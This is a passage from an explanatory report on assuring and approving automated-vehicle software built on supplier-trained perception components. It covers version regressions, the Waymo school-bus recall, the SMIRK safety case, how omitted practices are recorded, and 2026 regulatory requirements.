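| Re-validation | Repeat the tests of the detector and the car | Partly, for checks of the new training data and log |
| Re-approval | Update the assurance argument and decide whether the risk is acceptable | For evidence; the developer makes the decision |
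| Redeployment | Release the version in stages and watch the indicators | No, if the developer controls updates |

The supplier cannot retrain the component well without the developer's recordings, because its own data may contain no wheelchair users. The developer's internal re-approval is separate from any approval a regulator must give before the vehicle goes on the road.

### When a supplier ships a new version

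Suppliers also release new versions that nobody asked for, and these can introduce failures while improving the average. Suppose the pedestrian detector now in the cars misses 20 of 2,000 recorded encounters, and the new version misses 12 of the same 2,000. The miss rate has fallen from 1% to 0.6%. Comparing the versions encounter by encounter gives a less comfortable picture:

| | New version detects | New version misses | Total |
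|---|---|---|---|
| Old version detects | 1,972 | 8 | 1,980 |
| Old version misses | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 1,988 | 12 | 2,000 |

The new version finds 16 people the old one missed but misses eight the old one found. Engineers review the recordings of those eight and see that six show wheelchair users. The old version missed none of the test set's 60 encounters with wheelchair users, while the new one misses 10%. For everyone else, the miss rate has dropped from 1.0% to 0.3%.

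Even the better average is uncertain. Only the 24 encounters on which the versions disagree help determine which is better. These split 16 to 8, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time if the two versions were equally good. All six changes among wheelchair users were for the worse, which would happen by chance only one time in 64. But the engineers singled out this group after seeing the results, so they should record new encounters with wheelchair users and run both versions on them.

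If the weakness is real, the developer can keep the old version until the supplier corrects the new one. The developer could accept the new version earlier if tests show that the lidar obstacle detector reliably stops the car for wheelchair users. The contract should therefore let the developer keep and reinstall old versions.

After an update to the detector, the developer must repeat the detection test, test the converted network on the vehicle's computer, and test the complete vehicle function. This applies even if the supplier has changed only its conversion software. The developer must also recheck anything it tuned to the old version, including detection thresholds, confidence corrections and monitors trained on the old detector's mistakes.

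Next, engineers can install the new version alongside the old one in cars on the road, so that both process the same new scenes but only the old one controls the car. This works well for testing detection, but it cannot show how other drivers would have reacted to the new version's decisions.

A staged release lets engineers observe those reactions while limiting the number of cars at risk, but rare faults take time to appear. If the new version wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A hundred cars that each meet two stopped school buses a day would take 15 days to reach that number.

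### Waymo and stopped school buses

A 2025 Waymo software release had an effect of this kind. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars also had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), another Waymo filing with NHTSA, explains how the two aims conflicted.

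The release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car stopping or stopped for a school bus might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. The features that avoid blocking priority vehicles existed before the release but had not caused this behaviour. It is unclear from the filing whether the changed prediction method was learned. Either way, testing only prediction accuracy could have missed the problem, because it arose from how the rest of the software used the predictions.

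Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded too early. Engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause in October. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open its own investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. After validation, Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritised avoiding an obstruction over staying stopped for a bus, and made other improvements around school buses. On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. The filing of 10 December covers 3,067 vehicles and reports no collisions and 12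 citations related to the behaviour, all from before 15 November.

Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, describes one case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

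This failure seems to have had a different cause, though the NTSB's account is still preliminary. The recall concerned a car's software determining that the car was in the way, whereas in January a person gave the car wrong information. An indicator that counted only the original fault would have made the fix look successful. Counting every departure while a stop arm is out would have caught both failures.

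Education Week (2026) reported that the Austin school district had documented 23 incidents by late January, some of them after the recall. On 6 November, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, a formal review of whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update.

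The update therefore did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses, but it is unclear whether they did so less often afterward. The fault had been widespread for only about two months before the update was complete, while NHTSA may have counted later incidents over a much longer period, so a lower rate could still have produced most of the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is confidential, and Waymo has not published the number of school bus encounters, which is needed to calculate a rate. Waymo also says it has received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation.

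### If a supplier had made the software

Waymo trains its own components, owns all the affected cars and controls their updates. It finished installing the correction 18 days after deciding to make it. A developer that had bought the prediction component could still have noticed the rise in incidents. If it had kept the old version, it could have run both versions on the recording of 22 September and compared their predictions to find the cause.

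A developer that had bought its prediction component might not have needed the supplier for the correction either. The main change Waymo describes is to the priority between two driving aims, and a developer with its own planning software could make that change without altering the prediction component.

A developer that had bought the whole driving system would have had to wait for the supplier to reproduce the fault, fix it and test the fix. Meanwhile, the developer could have asked to go back to the release before August, which did not show the behaviour, or kept its cars away from schools during school bus hours. Education Week reported that school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo for a similar restriction.

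The developer would also have had to answer the regulator. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) shows how much a developer may need to obtain from suppliers. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had encountered and which software version was running in each incident. It requested video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation to 30 seconds after, along with the planned paths and the predicted movements of other road users. It asked for the date of every relevant design change since March 2020, the reason for it, and the versions before and after. It also asked about changes that might reach the cars in the next 120 days. The penalty for failing to answer can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

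A buyer cannot answer these questions from a component's outputs alone. The buyer also needs a version history, advance notice of changes, and an engineer at the supplier who can use the logs to explain the component's decisions. The buyer has to secure all three in the contract, before the first incident.

### Duties to report events in service

In the United States, an NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. NHTSA uses the reports to look for patterns that may indicate a defect. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, Waymo informed the agency that day and submitted the required report five days later, according to NHTSA. In May 2026, NHTSA sought to renew its authority to collect the reports for three more years, with simpler requirements.

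The crash order is a weak safeguard against faults like the one with school buses, because a car can pass many stopped buses without hitting anyone. The letter to Waymo has separate instructions for incidents that the order does not require companies to report. Companies must also notify NHTSA of safety defects, as Waymo did in its recall filings, but only after they have decided that a defect exists.

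The UN rules will require manufacturers to report more than crashes. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, manufacturers will have to monitor their vehicles in service and report "critical and significant occurrences". The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules in June 2026, and the United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the regulation, provisionally number 185, on 30 July. It will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of participating countries object.

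A parallel UN text covers countries under a different treaty, including the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that each country decides whether to put all or part of the text into its own rules. The text alone therefore gives US developers no new duties.

Details of the UN reporting system are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, a summary of the drafters' progress, lists guidance on safety performance indicators and report templates among the finished topics. The drafters are still working on examples of reportable events and on how to measure driving outside the ODD. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the European Commission proposed further amendments in October 2026, including a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

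The European Union's own regulation for fully automated vehicles already requires manufacturers to report specified data from vehicles in use to the authorities that approved them. Under both the EU and the UN rules, the manufacturer must report an event even if a supplier's component caused it. If the manufacturer has only days to report, the supplier cannot take a month to analyse a recording.

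## Arguing that the vehicle is safe when some evidence is missing

The developer has to combine the results of all this work in a safety case before its cars enter service. Regulators may examine it then, and a court may do so after a crash. If a supplier trained the pedestrian detector, some of the evidence will be missing, and the developer has to show without that evidence that the car is safe enough.

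### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians at dusk". The evidence might be a report of 299 encounters without a miss. The argument explains why that report supports the claim: the encounters were independent, the team recorded them after the supplier had frozen the detector, and they resemble the dusk scenes in the ODD.

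A weak argument is harder to notice than missing evidence, because a report may be accurate and still not support the claim. For instance, if the team recorded all 299 encounters in summer, nobody in them wore a winter coat, so they don't support a claim that covers people who do.

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, warn against writing the safety case at the end of a project by collecting the documents that standards require. In their experience, this is common in the car industry. Teams that gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have, a bias that has led to severe incidents in aviation. A buyer can easily do the same with the documents a supplier is willing to share.

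Loba and colleagues want teams to develop the safety argument alongside the vehicle. They build on an older scheme in which the team writes a preliminary version after reviewing the requirements, an interim version after the initial design and an operational version before service. A buyer should write the preliminary version before signing a contract, so that it knows which evidence to ask for while the supplier still wants the order.

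### SMIRK, a complete published example

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a learned component, published along with the software and 185 gigabytes of image data. SMIRK, which brakes automatically for pedestrians on country roads, exists only in a simulator, and the team warns against using it in a real vehicle. They believe theirs is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its inventors.

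A radar tracks objects ahead. If one is less than four seconds from a collision, the software passes the latest camera image to a YOLOv5 detector to check whether the object is a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then checks the result. Its main part is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. Because the autoencoder learned from the training images, a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar object. A few rules also reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the object passes every check, the car brakes at full power.

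The team limited the ODD to a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with a maximum speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and no more than one upright pedestrian. They identified two hazards: failing to detect a pedestrian, and braking for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"). Even for this simple system, AMLAS requires 34 pieces of evidence.

| Stage | Pieces | What they contain for SMIRK |
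|---|---|---|
| Scoping | 7 | Vehicle-level requirements, ODD, descriptions of the system and component |
| Machine-learning requirements | 4 | Limits on errors, results of a formal inspection |
| Data management | 9 | Data requirements, three datasets, log of how the team made them, results of checks |
| Model learning | 5 | Development log, the model, internal test results |
| Verification | 4 | Test plan and results on unused data |
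| Deployment | 5 | Driving scenarios, results of whole-system tests, log of known errors |

Twelve of the 34 are templates and completed arguments, two for each stage.

The team generated every image by script. Eight simulated people each crossed the road or walked along it in 616 scenarios, and five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, stood in for other objects. The team trained the detector on three of the people, used two others in internal tests, and kept the remaining three (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker) for the final verification. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model carried out that verification.

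### What an assessor would find in the results

The verification set contained 208,884 images. The table compares three of the requirements with the results.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector and autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, per image | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m, per image | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

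The team then ran SMIRK in 25 complete scenarios with a pedestrian, and it started braking at the first opportunity in every one. In two of these, the pedestrian was so close that the car still hit them, once at almost its full speed of 16 m/s and once at about 3 m/s. In 13 further scenarios, SMIRK did not brake for the simple shapes. It also passed when the team repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10%.

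A careful assessor would object to Borg and colleagues' conclusion that SMIRK meets all its requirements. One written requirement allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to have more than one miss. With the autoencoder, the measured rate is 2.3%, which appears to pass only because the results table uses a limit of 3%. Without the autoencoder, the detector meets this requirement but makes too many false detections, so neither version meets both requirements as written.

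More seriously, the autoencoder raised the number of missed images of men from 54 to 2,600, or from 0.08% to 3.8%. The only man in the verification set was the construction worker, while the three people in the training images wore casual or business clothes, so the autoencoder probably treated him as an unfamiliar object. The team's log of known errors covers distant children and partly hidden pedestrians but not this effect.

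SMIRK also keeps ignoring any object that the autoencoder has rejected once, so a single wrong rejection can stop the car from braking for a person at all. The published figures are per image, so an assessor would have to find out how many of the construction worker's 616 scenarios included a wrong rejection. He appeared in four of the whole-system tests, and SMIRK braked each time, but four successes only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 53%.

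Another requirement is that the detector must work "irrespective of" a pedestrian's appearance. Verification cannot show this either, because the more than 200,000 images show only three people, which is too small a sample of differences in clothing and build.

The team acknowledges other limits. The simulator contains only what somebody has added, so the images have little variety in anything other than pedestrians. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and every shape has a simple spherical one, so more realistic radar might change the results. The autoencoder was unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. Industrial partners were very reluctant to be named in anything that might imply liability, so the team removed most of the record of who did what. In a real project, an assessor would need that record to judge whether the right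 people did the work.

### What Level 4 would add

SMIRK assists a driver, so it is a Level 1 system. The team rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. A robotaxi has no such driver, so a limit of 7% missed images would need a different justification.

The architecture would have to change too. SMIRK brakes only if the radar, the detector and the safety cage all indicate a pedestrian. This reduces ghost braking, but an error in any of them can prevent the car from stopping for a person. A Level 4 car needs at least one other channel, such as a lidar obstacle detector, that can trigger the brakes independently of the detector.

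The car would also have to recognise cyclists, vehicles and people lying on the road, detect when it is leaving its ODD and reach a minimal risk condition. The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog but could not distinguish the simple shapes from pedestrians, so the final version receives only the area around the detected object. A Level 4 developer would need both a whole-image monitor and an object monitor, with a separate argument for each.

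### Removing the evidence about training

A robotaxi developer that bought SMIRK's detector and safety cage as a sealed product could not supply nine of the 34 pieces of evidence in full: the development data, the internal test data, the log of how the team made the data, the results of checking the data, the model development log, the model itself, the internal test results, and the completed arguments about the data and about model learning. The other 25 would still be available if the supplier described the component well enough.

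| Claim | Without control of training | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements follow from the vehicle's hazards | Survives | None needed |
| The development data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Falls | Inspection by a third party, if the supplier agrees |
| The type of model and its settings are suitable | Falls | The supplier's development log |
| The component meets its error limits on unused data | Survives in part | Recordings made after the supplier freezes the component |
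| The component rejects objects unlike the training data | Falls as worded | A new claim about named objects that must not trigger braking |
| The component works for pedestrians of any appearance | Becomes weaker | Tests with many more people, a lidar channel, lower speeds |
| The installed system handles the component's errors | Survives | Tests of the vehicle's monitors and fallback |

A developer sometimes has to rewrite a claim because the evidence for it is unavailable. For example, SMIRK's team required the system to reject unfamiliar objects and defined "unfamiliar" by comparison with the training data. A developer who buys the component cannot see that data, but can instead claim that the car does not brake hard for cones, litter bins or animals below a certain size, and test it with each of them, although this claim covers only the listed objects.

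Knowing the training data can also show that a claim has less support than it seemed to have. A buyer who saw only the detector's low miss rate would have no reason to suspect that it was trained on data from only three people. An assessor who knew this would ask for tests with children, wheelchair users, and people in work clothes and winter coats before accepting the claim about appearance.

### How to record an omitted practice

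Once the developer has decided that it cannot apply a practice, the safety case should give the reason, the substitute, the remaining doubt and the resulting limit on use. An invented entry for a robotaxi with a finished pedestrian detector might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Practice | Analyse the training data for missing kinds of road user |
| Reason | On 3 March the supplier refused in writing to open the data to the developer or to an independent assessor |
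| Substitute | Test of version 4.2 at dusk on 299 encounters with each of five kinds of pedestrian, with no misses |
| Remaining doubt | Miss rate of up to 1% for each kind; unknown for kinds that the team did not list |
| Limit on use | After sunset, at most 30 km/h beside parked vehicles; no driving without a working lidar channel |
| Review | At every new version, and whenever lidar registers a person whom the detector missed |

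If a practice is marked "not applicable" without a reason, an assessor can't tell which of three situations the entry describes. The practice may make no sense for a neural network, like a rule about naming variables, in which case a one-line explanation is enough. It may concern snow when the ODD has none, in which case the entry also needs a reminder to reopen the question if the service moves north. Or the practice may have been valuable but the supplier refused access, in which case "not applicable" is false and the entry should say "not applied".

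The assessor should first check that the substitute has the same purpose as the omitted practice. Analysing training data can reveal groups of people nobody thought of, so a test of five listed groups cannot fully replace it. The assessor can then estimate how much harm the gap could do. Suppose one pedestrian in 500 belongs to an unlisted group, the detector misses all of them, and the lidar channel independently misses one in 100. The car then fails to react to one pedestrian in 50,000 because of this gap. That may fit within the overall target, but the car fails to react to one in 100 people in the group, which is probably unacceptable at 40 km/h. A lower speed reduces both the number of collisions and the injuries they cause.

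Ullrich and colleagues similarly write that if observations do not confirm the assumptions built into a model and its data, engineers can either narrow the scope until the assumptions hold or change the method. The buyer of a finished detector can rarely change the method, so most of the buyer's entries will end in a limit on use. The car itself has to enforce that limit. For example, a ban on fast driving after sunset has no effect if it is written in the safety case but not built into the planner.

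An assessor should also read the entries together, because if the same 1,495 encounters replace the analysis of the data, the label checks and the training for robustness, a mistake in those recordings undermines all three. Each entry has to name a version because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the owners of proprietary language models may update them outside the control of the company using them.

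### Whether tests can outweigh ignorance of the training

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and self-driving companies in the United States, argued in its comments on the UN's draft rules that a vehicle's performance matters more than how it was developed. It wrote that regulating a company's process "does not establish a safety performance floor" and depends on the judgement of the people involved, even with outside reviewers. Its members have an interest in the outcome because they would have to pay for the extra documentation.

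SMIRK still gives the argument some support. The team followed AMLAS, held two formal inspections and completed all 34 pieces of evidence, but the problem with the construction worker showed up only in the test results. There is also no accepted way to convert good records into a failure rate. Ullrich and colleagues concluded in 2024 that it was still unclear how biased or poor data specifically affect safety.

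People who insist on evidence about the development process reply that tests cannot demonstrate the low failure rates that matter most. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without causing a severe injury to show with 95% confidence that it causes fewer than one per 100 million miles. That would take 1,000 cars six years if each drove 50,000 miles a year. Every major software change would cast doubt on whether the earlier miles still counted, and the public would bear the risk while the evidence accumulated. Loba and colleagues therefore reject the idea that a company can establish safety simply by testing more after development.

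There is also no agreed pass mark for driving performance. The UN draft requires the system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", but the Alliance itself complains that nobody has defined how to measure this.

An example with invented numbers suggests where each side may be right. Suppose a good detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians and a bad one misses 2%. Engineers estimate the chance of getting a bad detector at 10% from a supplier with thorough records and 50% from a supplier that shares nothing. Each supplier's detector then passes a test without a miss.

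| Chance that the detector is bad | Thorough records | No records |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 50% |
| After 20 encounters | 7% | 41% |
| After 299 encounters | 0.04% | 0.3% |

Training records hardly matter after 299 encounters, but they still make a large difference after 20. Tests can therefore make up for missing records in conditions that the developer can reproduce hundreds of times, such as an adult crossing at dusk. For rare conditions, and for those that nobody thought to test, the records are often the only warning available before an accident. A developer without them has to rely on better-understood parts of the car, such as the stopping rule and the lidar channel.

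The 10% and 50% are guesses, and the conclusion for rare conditions depends heavily on them. Nobody has measured how much less often suppliers with good documentation deliver bad detectors than other suppliers do. Until somebody does, an assessor should be as wary of a claim based on good paperwork as of one based on 20 encounters.

### What approval rules require in December 2026

UN News (2026) reports that the UN regulation on automated driving systems, due to take effect at the end of January 2027, will require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system throughout the driving system's life and to show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed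 tests with a pass mark. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the draft of the parallel global text, which covers the United States, set no quantitative performance requirements and prescribed no technology.

Much therefore depends on how the approval authority judges the argument. The drafters are preparing guidance on evidence, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes it as still needing restructuring after a workshop that ended in May. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a list of open items in October still included how to generate evidence and test whether a safety case is suitable. In the meantime, two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same gap. Only the authority that grants the approval must have the specified expertise, and the other participating countries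 normally recognise its decision.

The UN system also covers suppliers' work. Regulation No. 157, the older UN rule for automated lane keeping, requires the manufacturer to ensure, through contracts or other arrangements, that suppliers' safety management meets most of the requirements that apply to its own. A UN paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained component as a new version that needs to be validated and assessed again, whoever retrained it.

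Under the European Union's regulation for fully automated vehicles, authorities assess whether the manufacturer's safety concept addresses the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks, and whether the validation results, particularly from simulation, are sound. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the EU is likely to add the UN regulation to its type-approval system soon after adoption.

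Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems in type-approved vehicles from most of the Act, including its detailed requirements on training data for high-risk systems. However, the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. Future type-approval rules could therefore require evidence about training data that the buyer of a finished detector does not have. The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models, except some open models, to give documentation to companies that build on those models. It is unclear whether a specialised driving model such as Alpamayo counts as general-purpose under the Act.

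In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to drive safely and legally. The government's safety principles under the Act must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how the vehicle drives, even if it bought the software. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. The Act makes it a crime to withhold certain safety information from the authorities or give them false information, so a misleading "not applicable" could lead to prosecution as well as a failed assessment.

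In the US, by contrast, no federal authority approves a vehicle before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which must be objective. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) lists a valid safety case among the requirements of the global text, which does not bind US manufacturers by itself. The Alliance doubts that requirements for safety cases and safety management fit into federal vehicle standards and suggests that separate regulations might be better. Federal policy has meanwhile moved towards fewer requirements. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that NHTSA asked in January which existing standards no longer serve a meaningful safety purpose. A US developer may therefore be able to launch a vehicle without showing a federal official how it dealt with missing training records. It may have to explain this after an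 accident, because federal law treats a defect in a vehicle's original equipment as a defect in the vehicle.

As regulators and drafters have described them, none of these rules allows a manufacturer to provide weaker evidence of safety because it didn't control training, and none requires it to train its own components. An authority in Europe could approve a robotaxi with a finished detector if the substitute evidence and the limits on use showed that the remaining risk was reasonable. The supplier's refusal belongs in the record as the reason for the gap, but the manufacturer is still responsible for the risk.
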